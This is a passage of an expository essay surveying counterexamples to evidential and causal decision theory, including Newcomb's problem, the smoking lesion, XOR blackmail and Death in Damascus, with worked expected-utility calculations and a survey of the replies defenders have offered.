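# Counterexamples to decision theories and what their history says about the theories' maturity

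## Decision theories and what counts as a counterexample

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things the agent does not know. A decision theory is a general rule for identifying the option a rational agent would take in a given situation, and that option is called the theory's verdict. Rival theories mostly agree about everyday choices, so philosophers compare them on unusual ones, often invented for the purpose. A counterexample is a case offered as proof that a theory has gone wrong. Every leading theory has faced several since 1969, and most still have defenders, because there is more than one way to answer a counterexample.

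### Expected utility

A decision problem consists of a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and a value for the outcome of each option in each state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The options are carrying it and leaving it, and the states are rain and no rain. Numbers called utilities represent how strongly the walker prefers each outcome: 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 10 for staying dry without one. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 0.6, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since its utility is 5 in either state, and leaving it has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should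 carry it.

The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the three utilities are changed to 2, 4 and 8, their order stays the same, but carrying now scores 4 and leaving scores 4.4. Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not.

Taking an umbrella has no effect on the rain, but many acts do bear on the states, and then the calculation needs conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If 50 students in a class of 100 study, and 45 of those 50 pass, the probability of passing given studying is 45/50, or 0.9. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student overlooks this. She reasons that she should not study, because whether she is going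 to pass or fail, she would have more fun not studying. This is an argument from dominance, where one option dominates another if it does better in every state. It fails because her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and only 0.2 if she does not. With utilities of 1 for a pass after studying, −8 for a fail after studying, 5 for a pass without studying and −2 for a fail without it, studying scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and not studying scores (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6.

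### The evidential and causal formulas

Studying is evidence that a student will pass, and it also helps the student pass. Evidence and influence usually occur together, but one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. So a theory that weights outcomes by "the probability given the act" has to specify whether it means evidence or influence.

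Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses the ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The formula multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o of act A by the probability of o given that the agent does A, then adds up the results. In effect, it ranks acts by how glad the agent would be to learn that they had chosen each one.

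Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the utilities and changes the weights:

EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, o would result) × U(o)

Robert Stalnaker proposed this in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. The idea has a problem with chancy acts, since there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed had someone tossed it. Lewis therefore offered another version in 1981. For each complete hypothesis K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act, it weights the utility of doing A under K by the unconditional probability of K. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the different versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

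EDT and CDT also agree in most everyday decisions. Both formulas give an act the same value if the act and the state together determine the outcome, the agent cannot influence the state, and the act is no evidence about the state. For the theories to disagree, the act must be strong evidence about something it cannot affect.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

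| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's original was vaguer about the predictor. As Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out, he wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the forecasts, and they put a figure of 90% on it to make calculation possible. Treat utility as proportional to money, and suppose that whichever option the agent takes, there is a 0.9 probability that the predictor foresaw it. The EDT calculation is then:

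- One box: (0.9 × $1,000,000) + (0.1 × $0) = $900,000
- Both boxes: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000

On EDT, taking one box is better by a wide margin, and it would still be better with a less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one box is worth 1,000,000p, and both are worth 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The first amount is larger when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

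The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect CDT's recommendation, because nothing the agent does now will change what is already in the closed box. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000x. Taking both is worth 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x), or 1,000,000x + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of x.

The usual 90% calculation for EDT assumes that the predictor correctly foresees 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that a predictor who is "right 90 percent of the time" might instead be someone 90% of whose forecasts come true, which does not give EDT the numbers it needs. Suppose the predictor expects only 10 of 1,000 players to take one box. If 90% of each kind of forecast comes true, 9 of those 10 take one box, but so do 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 one-boxers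 then find a million dollars. EDT still favours taking one box here, by about $83,000 to $2,100, but EDT's verdict would flip if the predictor expected fewer than about one player in 9,000 to do so.

People have never agreed on the right choice in Newcomb's problem. In 1974 Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, gave his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick, who had sorted the first 148 letters from readers trying to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. But professional philosophers slightly favoured both boxes, by 39.0% to 31.2%, in a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

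### Five ways a case can count against a theory

In the most familiar type of counterexample, the *wrong verdict*, the theory gives a clear answer that the critic thinks is wrong. Newcomb's problem is an example, which two-boxers cite against EDT and one-boxers cite against CDT.

Sometimes a theory gives *no verdict*. Expected utility theory requires a number for every outcome, and some goods may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts these incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the theory. For example, someone might judge that an ascetic monk's life is not better than a happy libertine's, worse than it, or exactly as good. That person has no utilities for the two lives to put into the formula.

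An *unstable verdict* changes as the agent makes up their mind. In Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper, a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death is waiting in the one it predicted he would choose. The surer he becomes of going to one city, the better the other looks under CDT. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treat cases of this kind as fatal to CDT and use related cases against EDT.

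A theory can also lead its followers into a *predictable loss*. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT voluntarily takes a deal that loses money on average, then extend it to a series of deals in which the loss is certain. This objection rests less on intuition about the case than on calculating the loss, but the loss counts against CDT only if losing money in such a set-up is a sign of irrationality.

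The last type is the *undefined calculation*. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the stake is 2ⁿ/n dollars, which the player wins when n is odd and pays when n is even. Weighted by their probabilities, the payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they approach a total of about 0.69. Added in a different order, they can approach any total or grow without limit, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. Unlike in the choice between monk and libertine, every outcome has a utility and a probability, but the game still has no expected utility. EDT's formula faces a broader worry of the same type. Wolfgang Spohn and Levi have both argued that a person who is still deliberating should not assign probabilities to their own options. If they are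 right, there is no P(A) to divide by when calculating the conditional probability P(o | A), so EDT is undefined for every choice.

### Four replies

A counterexample is usually a short argument: the theory recommends a particular choice in some case, a rational agent would not make that choice, and so the theory is false. Defenders have disputed each step.

Some defenders of a theory *accept the verdict* and deny that it is irrational. When one-boxers ask defenders of CDT why they aren't rich, the defenders accept that they will leave with only $1,000 and answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual set-up that rewards irrationality. Several of the two-boxers who wrote to Nozick regretted that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but did not change their minds.

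Others *deny that the case is possible*. Thirteen of the 148 letters called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more held that such a predictor could not exist without contradiction. One physicist objected that the predictor would have to gather information faster than light. Jeffrey came to a subtler version of this reply. According to Joyce's *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), Jeffrey argued that people in Newcomb's position have so much evidence tying their acts to the state of the boxes that they cannot see their choices as free, and so are not making decisions at all. Joyce disagrees, arguing that a deliberating agent can create enough new evidence about what they are about to do to outweigh the old correlations, so the problem is a real decision and a real counterexample to EDT. The Pasadena game met a similar objection. Mark Colyvan called the choice of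 whether to play ill-posed, and Hájek and Nover argued in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that it is well posed.

A defender may instead *redescribe the case*, granting that it could happen but arguing that, properly described, it does not produce the verdict the critic attributes to the theory. Schmidtz and Wright show that if the columns of Newcomb's table are labelled "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", instead of by what the predictor foresaw, neither option dominates. They also draw a distinction that the story tends to blur, between knowing that my choice has no influence on the closed box, in which case I take both boxes, and being unable to rule out some influence, in which case I have reason to take one. A person who reasons causally can thus end up taking one box because they are less sure than the story demands about how the predictor works. On the evidential side, *Impartiality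 and causal decision theory* credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the fullest defence of the view that EDT gives correct answers in every problem to which a theory of rational choice applies.

The remaining option is to *repair the theory*. CDT began as a repair. Faced with Newcomb's problem, Stalnaker kept the rule of maximising expected utility but replaced the probabilities used to calculate it. Jeffrey for a time tried a smaller change to EDT, under which agents should choose only ratifiable options, those that still look best once the agent is sure of choosing them. *Metatickles and ratificationism* places evidential theorists' possible responses on a scale from stonewalling, to defending the unrevised theory, to conservative revision.

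### What it takes to overturn a theory

Given these replies, a case overturns a theory only if one also judges that the verdict is too bad to accept, the case is possible, and the description is fair. Repairing the theory concedes that the case defeats the old version, and leaves open whether the new one is the same theory. The case alone does not settle these judgements, and philosophers make them differently in different fields. Weatherson (2003) observes in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that a single contrary intuition is usually enough to defeat a proposal in the theory of knowledge, whereas utilitarians in ethics have kept their theory for generations despite cases where it seems to give the wrong answer.

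Weatherson thinks the ethicists are closer to the right practice. He would judge a theory by how many intuitions it contradicts and how strong they are, whether it has unacceptable general consequences, whether its concepts are theoretically significant, and how simple it is. A theory that does worse on the first test can still be better overall. He adds that a counterexample does less damage when the case is obscure or fantastic, or when the theory's defender can explain why intuition misleads us there. Newcomb's predictor is fantastic enough that defenders of any theory can use this point, but it helps them less if a critic can produce an everyday case with the same structure.

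Judgements about cases and general principles can also correct each other. Nozick, in his lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, compares the relation to that between data and scientific laws. A simple principle that fits four judgements we already accept lends support to a fifth that it implies. But the lack of an acceptable principle that yields a judgement is not a conclusive reason to drop it, because the judgement may stand alone. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, warns against fitting a theory too closely to verdicts on cases, since some of them will be errors. One mistaken intuition can lead someone to discard a true theory at its first apparent counterexample, or to build the mistake into the theory by patching it.

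Much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem relies on analogies with clearer cases, and Nozick set a condition on these too, in his comments on the readers' letters. He wrote that whoever offers a similar case with an obvious answer must explain why the hard case is less clear, and that the explanation must not bear on the choice. Challenging the other side to explain the difference is not enough, because whatever makes one case hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently. Nozick applied this condition to his own arguments for taking both boxes and to a reader's claim that Newcomb's problem is "isomorphic" with a game in which the human moves first and in full view.

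## Cases against evidential decision theory

### Jeffrey's theory and the dominance argument

Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954, which economists still treat as standard, distinguishes acts, which the agent controls, from states of the world, which the agent does not. It gives sensible results only if the agent thinks the states are independent of the acts. Jeffrey's theory of 1965 removed that restriction. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, so an agent can assign a probability to a state given an act, as a student deciding whether to study must. Jeffrey's theory also does not require an account of what causation is.

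Newcomb's problem put this theory in conflict with the principle of dominance. Spelled out, the argument against EDT has four premises:

1. The million is already in the closed box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that.
2. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one option does better than another in every state, and the choice has no influence on which state obtains, a rational agent does not take the worse option.
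4. EDT recommends taking one box.

The first premise is part of the story and the second is arithmetic, so evidentialists have to reject the third or the fourth. Those who take one box reject the third. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning misleads the student. Causal theorists think this is because studying influences the result, while evidentialists think it is because studying is evidence about the result. The student's case fits both explanations. On the evidentialist one, dominance doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem either, since the choice is strong evidence about the closed box.

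Nozick illustrated the third premise with a friend who can see into the closed box. Whatever the friend sees, they will want you to take both boxes. Arif Ahmed, EDT's leading defender, replies to arguments of this kind that someone who knows the contents faces a different problem. Once you know what is in the box, you learn nothing more about it from your choice, so EDT also recommends taking both. Ahmed sees nothing wrong with preferring one box before learning the contents and two boxes afterwards, and thinks that anyone who insists otherwise has assumed that EDT is false.

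Some two-boxers reject the third premise. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to it and defend two-boxing on other grounds. To persuade anyone who is not already a causal theorist, the dominance argument needs support from a case in which EDT's verdict looks wrong to nearly everybody.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Nozick's 1969 paper already contained a possible counterexample, in which a person deciding whether to go to graduate school may have inherited a gene that causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a liking for academic life. The best-known version, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, is about smoking. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan knows all this, would enjoy smoking, and is deciding whether to smoke.

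Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 90% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. The lesion lowers a person's utility by 100 units, and smoking raises it by 1. Out of every 100 people, 18 smoke and have the lesion, and 16 smoke without having it. The probability of having the lesion is therefore 18/34, or about 0.53, for a smoker and 2/66, or about 0.03, for a non-smoker.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
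|---|---|---|
| EDT | (0.529 × −100) + 1 = −51.9 | 0.030 × −100 = −3.0 |
| CDT | (0.2 × −100) + 1 = −19 | 0.2 × −100 = −20 |

Applied this way, EDT recommends abstaining by a wide margin, even though abstaining does not protect anyone. The statistician Radford Neal writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that he knows of no one who disputes that Susan should smoke.

Ellery Eells's answer, the tickle defence, rejects the fourth premise and its counterparts in other cases by arguing that EDT, properly applied, does not give the bad advice. The most plausible way for the lesion to make people smoke, as Schwarz puts it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, is by giving them an urge, and people can usually tell whether they have an urge. Suppose that 90% of carriers and 20% of others feel it, that nearly everyone who feels it smokes, and that the lesion affects smoking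 in no other way. If Susan feels the urge, the probability that she has the lesion is already 0.53, whether or not she smokes. Smoking now scores −51.9 and abstaining −52.9, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

Eells extended the idea to Newcomb's problem. He assumed that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence that the act could provide, and so takes both boxes.

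Skyrms found a gap in Eells's argument. Suppose, as Eells's view suggests, that the evidential link between act and prediction weakens as the agent becomes sure of what they will do. An undecided agent still sees a strong link, so one box looks better and they drift towards it. As they grow surer, the link weakens until the million is only 0.1 percentage points more probable given one box than given two. The extra chance of a million is then worth exactly $1,000, so the options tie and deliberation stops with the agent almost resolved to take one box. Huttegger replies that a careful agent has no reason to stop thinking while the act still carries information. If further reflection keeps weakening the link even at a tie, every starting point leads to two-boxing. This repairs Eells's argument for agents whose reflection uncovers everything their act would reveal, but Huttegger concedes that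 EDT and CDT can still conflict for agents who expect not to be fully effective.

The defence also fails if the lesion affects how people reason instead of what they want. Suppose that everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, and that the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule such as CDT. Susan then can't learn more about whether she has the lesion from her urges than from her choice. Ahmed calls this version absurd, because a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of it, for whom CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. Eells held that rational agents would all use the same rule. Neal answers Ahmed that one can stipulate that everyone has heard of the lesion. Against Eells, decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people settle on different rules, and some of them must be mistaken. In this version, EDT appears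 to recommend paying a small fee to find out whether one has the lesion and then smoking whatever the answer, which Neal finds clearly irrational.

### Robots without a tickle

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski rebuilt the case to rule out the tickle defence. (A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument.) Demski also objected that the original case assumes people with the lesion smoke more, but if everyone follows EDT and so abstains, the correlation disappears.

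In the new case, half of all robots like smoking. Smoking is worth +10 to these smoke-lovers and −1 to the others, and being destroyed is worth −100 to every robot. A hunter has the serial numbers of all the smoke-lovers and destroys those robots whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs cannot access those utilities or observe the calculation, so the robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Every robot also occasionally smokes at random, so smoking always has a nonzero probability.

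Smoke-lovers who follow EDT would stop smoking if they all smoked freely, since smoking would then be nearly conclusive evidence of impending destruction, but they would start again if they smoked no more than the other robots, since it would then be no evidence at all. With equal numbers of each type, they settle at about 1.5 times the random rate. Smoking then raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 0.5 to 0.6, and the extra 0.1 chance of losing 100 exactly cancels the pleasure of 10. So EDT's smoke-lovers almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys all of them anyway, whereas CDT's smoke-lovers smoke and gain 10.

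This rules out the tickle defence, but it requires a strange agent, which Demski admits is badly designed. One reader objected that the problem comes from mixing two standpoints, because the robot considers the possibility that it dislikes smoking but values that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. The same reader changed the payoffs so that smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover who is about to be destroyed and −90 to one who is not, with abstaining worth 0. Smoke-loving EDT robots now infer from their own smoking that they are about to be destroyed, and rightly smoke. A CDT robot values smoking at (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −90) = −40 and abstains. Another reader defended CDT's caution, arguing that the robot doesn't know which type it is. The example is therefore better evidence that not knowing one's own utilities causes problems than that EDT in particular is at fault.

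### XOR blackmail

A case from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2015) leaves the agent's self-knowledge intact. "XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both. In a common version, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who is also a perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

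- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay
- there are termites, and the homeowner will not pay

The homeowner receives the letter, which explains all this. If the homeowner pays, the first condition must be true, so there are no termites and the loss is $1,000. If the homeowner refuses, there must be termites, and the loss is $1,000,000. EDT recommends paying because it compares these two losses. CDT recommends refusing because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

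Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. People who would pay get the letter only when their house has no termites, which is 99% of the time. On average, they lose $10,000 to termites and $990 to the blackmailer. People who would refuse get the letter only when they have termites, and lose $10,000 on average. Both groups have termites equally often, but the payers' willingness to pay makes it profitable to blackmail them.

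The tickle defence helps less here than in the lesion case, because the letter's truth depends on what the homeowner actually does, and no urge felt beforehand settles that. But Demski points out that EDT gives the right answer if the homeowner chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, before the letter comes. At that stage neither policy is evidence about termites, and refusing costs less. This doesn't help the smoking robots, because they have no earlier stage at which they know less and could choose a policy.

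### Paying for better news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", since it recommends acts for the news they bring. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis but think Newcomb's problem does not prove him right. EDT recommends taking one box, but so does functional decision theory (FDT), and not because doing so is good news. An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore wanted a case in which no rival theory shares EDT's recommendation.

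In one proposed counterexample, captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. His captors erase his memory after the choice. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he now sees red.

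If John is someone who refuses, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, the two lights are either both red, which leaves the probability at 0.9, or green and then red, which cancel out and leave it at 0.5. Because he doesn't know which round he is in, his probability falls between 0.5 and 0.9.

If there are 200 such captives, 100 for each side of the coin, and all of them refuse, the tails group sees 180 red lights and the heads group sees 20, so future victims see 90% of the red lights. If all of them pay, nine lights in each group are red instead of green. The totals become 189 and 29, and the victims' share falls to 86.7%, but the captors still torture 100 people. EDT recommends paying, provided John cares enough about torture relative to a dollar, while CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar.

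Isaacs and Levinstein claim several advantages over earlier cases:

- XOR blackmail needs an exotic predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself.
- In a 2008 case by Frank Arntzenius, EDT loses money only in the long run, and against a predictor who foresees whether bets will win.
- Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a set-up in which an evidential agent is sure to end up poorer than a causal one, but the two agents start with different beliefs about what they will do, so they arguably face different problems.
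- The tickle defence has nothing to work with, because what matters is whether John actually pays.

They also contrast John with an evidential agent who pays not to see inside Newcomb's closed box. That agent at least gets a benefit, since not seeing the contents will keep the agent from taking both boxes later. But no later decision depends on whether John rigs the light.

The weak point is John's uncertainty about which round it is, since philosophers disagree about how such uncertainty should affect beliefs. On one minority view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this by adding a second coin that makes one light bright and the other dim. No two experiences are then alike, and the main views agree that the probability of torture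 is 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he refuses. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's verdict, but reject such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option. Choosing a policy in advance would also help, as it does with the blackmailer, because payers and refusers have the same 50% chance of torture before any light flashes. The case counts against EDT applied to each choice as it comes, which is the version it was designed to attack.

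### Ahmed's defence

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) argues that EDT is the simpler theory, so causal theorists need to show that attending to causes leads to better decisions. It divides the alleged counterexamples into realistic cases and science fiction. It argues that in realistic cases, such as the smoking lesion, the tickle defence makes EDT's recommendations match CDT's, and that in Newcomb's problem, which it counts as science fiction, EDT's followers leave with more money. Ahmed adds cases of his own in which CDT seems to do worse. His *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) argues that people decide better by thinking about what their decisions reveal than about what they cause.

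In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz, a causal theorist, disputes part of the argument from simplicity. Ahmed calls causality "a pointless superstition", but CDT does not have to treat causation as a basic feature of the world, since it can ask what would happen if the agent chose each option. Ahmed also complains that CDT's calculations require extremely detailed hypotheses. Schwarz replies that this comes from starting with preferences that rank propositions by how good they would be as news. If one starts instead with preferences about how good it would be for propositions to be true, EDT's calculations become the laborious ones. Schwarz still grants that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this counts in its favour.

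The defence is strongest against the medical cases, where it removes the conflict without changing the theory. It works less well in John's case. Ahmed prefers to reserve the ostrich charge for theories that recommend tampering directly with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but reply that paying to dilute a warning is a mistake whatever one calls it.

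### Newcomb's problem with an ordinary predictor

In a paper of August 2026, Neal challenges the claim that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the predictor is right slightly more than half the time, and ordinary statistics could achieve that. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who always predicts the more common choice in each category correctly identifies about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By sometimes predicting at random, the predictor can correctly identify about 77% of each. To learn the rates, someone would have to fool a sample of people into thinking they faced the real problem, which would be expensive and unethical but possible.

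Making the figure apply to the person choosing is harder. A player who knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, and that the predictor asked only whether they study philosophy, can work out that the closed box is empty before deciding. Their choice then gives them no further evidence, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. Neal shows that the two theories still conflict if players don't know their category, or know it but have no idea how its members tend to choose. Players' private knowledge about themselves can still make the figures unreliable for them, and Neal treats this as the main threat to the set-up.

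Neal recommends taking two boxes in these realistic versions, and argues for it with an "impersonal" variant in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. Every closed box contains the million if most people take one box, and is empty if most take both. Players know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice. A typical player should treat their own choice as 80% reliable evidence of the majority's, so EDT recommends one box. Yet within any such population, the two-boxers leave with exactly $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal thinks the same reasoning applies to the standard problem, where some combination of common causes, perhaps upbringing, reading or genes, links the player's choice to the data behind the prediction. He argues that you would take both boxes if you knew which causes were at work, whatever they were, so you should take both without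 knowing.

Ahmed rejects that last step for the same reason as before, that learning the cause changes what the choice is evidence for. Neal has no independent proof of the step, but gives concrete cases in which it is easier to accept. Neal also suggests that people resist it because, as the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found, people facing uncertainty sometimes choose as if their choice could affect what is already settled. In Shafir and Tversky's version of Newcomb's problem, with about a dollar at stake and a fictitious prediction program, 65% of 40 participants took one box.

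Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would itself be conscious. A player could not then tell whether they were the person or the simulation. Taking one box costs $1,000 if they are the person, but causes the predictor to put in the million if they are the simulation. If the two are equally likely, CDT values one box over two by (0.5 × $1,000,000) − (0.5 × $1,000) = $499,500, so it recommends one box. If this is right, many people's inclination to take one box when the predictor is almost infallible is no evidence for EDT, because CDT gives the same advice. The argument assumes that a good enough simulation has experiences and would care what the real person receives. Neal also allows that a player who may be the simulation is arguably no longer in Newcomb's problem, since they cannot be sure that the boxes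 were filled before they chose.

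## Cases against causal decision theory and its repairs

CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem whatever the agent expects to do, because that option dominates. But when neither option dominates, CDT's recommendation depends on the probabilities the agent assigns to the states. If a predictor set the state based on a forecast of the agent's choice, those probabilities depend on what the agent expects to choose.

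### Death in Damascus

The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus. Death's appointment book lists the city where Death expects to find a man tomorrow, either Damascus or Aleppo. The book is extremely reliable, and the man survives only if he is in the other city.

Let survival be worth 1,000 and death 0, and let x be the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 1,000(1 − x) and going to Damascus is worth 1,000x, so he should go wherever he currently thinks Death is less likely to be. Suppose x starts at 0.4, so he leans towards Aleppo. His leaning is evidence that the book says Aleppo, so x rises past 0.5 and Damascus now looks better. If he then leans towards Damascus, x falls back below 0.5 and Aleppo looks better again. This is decision instability. Each choice is evidence that the other would have been better, so neither is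 ratifiable. Gibbard and Harper thought this was the right result for such a case. On EDT the two cities tie, since he can expect to die in either.

In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Abelard Podgorski criticises CDT here both for the instability and for making the verdict depend on the man's forecast of his own behaviour. If he knows he is lazy and will probably stay put, then under CDT his laziness is a reason to travel. Joyce, who defends CDT, agrees that an agent's initial beliefs about what they will do should not settle what they ought to do, since deliberation can overturn those beliefs.

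The symmetric case is only a weak objection to CDT, because it is hard to say what a better theory would recommend. Levinstein and Soares offer functional decision theory as an answer, but many philosophers are content to call either city permissible. The objection is stronger if one of the unstable options is plainly better.

### Egan's cases

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases of that type, similar to ones Reed Richter had used against CDT in the 1980s. In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Let a world without psychopaths be worth 5 to Paul, his death −100, and leaving things alone 0. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. Pressing wouldn't make him one,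 so CDT uses that figure and values pressing at (0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × −100) = 3.95. Since this is more than 0, CDT recommends pressing. But if Paul presses, he should conclude that he is probably a psychopath and will die.

In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred, a loathsome dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion causes murderous tendencies and also ruins a shooter's aim. Mary thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion and probably won't shoot. Joyce later assigned utilities to the outcomes: −30 for shooting with the lesion, 10 for shooting without it, and 0 for not shooting. If p is the probability that Mary has the lesion, the expected utility of shooting is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p, which is positive only when p is below 0.25. Mary's p is low, so CDT recommends shooting. But the lesion makes people more likely to shoot, so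 the more Mary leans towards shooting, the higher p should be.

These cases influenced philosophers whom Newcomb's problem had not persuaded. Egan agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem, so accepting his objection does not require becoming a one-boxer. Nor can a causal theorist easily dismiss the objection as another case of managing the news. A player who takes one box is responding to evidence about money that the choice cannot affect. Paul, by contrast, is worried about an effect of his act, because pressing the button will kill him if he is a psychopath. According to Egan, CDT goes wrong by having agents hold fixed their initial views about what would cause what, when they should anticipate what they will learn by acting. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, describes the force of this point as widely accepted, with Joyce as a prominent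 dissenter.

### Deliberating to a resting point

Joyce replies that Mary stops deliberating too soon. Her deliberation gives her evidence about the lesion without further inquiry, and she should use it before she acts. Skyrms had already modelled this kind of deliberation. In his model, an agent assigns probabilities to their own acts, computes the acts' expected utilities, and shifts probability towards the better act in proportion to the difference in expected utility. The new probabilities change what the agent believes about the states, so the agent recalculates and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

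Suppose the probability of the lesion is 0.85 if Mary shoots and 0.10 if she does not. If q is her probability of shooting, her overall probability of having the lesion is 0.10 + 0.75q.

| Probability of shooting | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1375 | 4.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | −9 |

When Mary's probability that she will shoot is 0.05, shooting looks good, so she leans towards it. At 0.50 it looks bad, so she leans away. She settles at 0.20, where the probability that she has the lesion is exactly 0.25 and both options are worth 0. On Joyce's view, CDT applies only once she has settled, and it does not require her to shoot.

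The main complaint against Joyce's theory is that it permits Mary to shoot or refrain, whereas most people who share Egan's intuition think she should refrain. Podgorski makes the same point with a version of Death in Damascus in which the man's friends and family live in Aleppo, so he would rather die there than alone in Damascus.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
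| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

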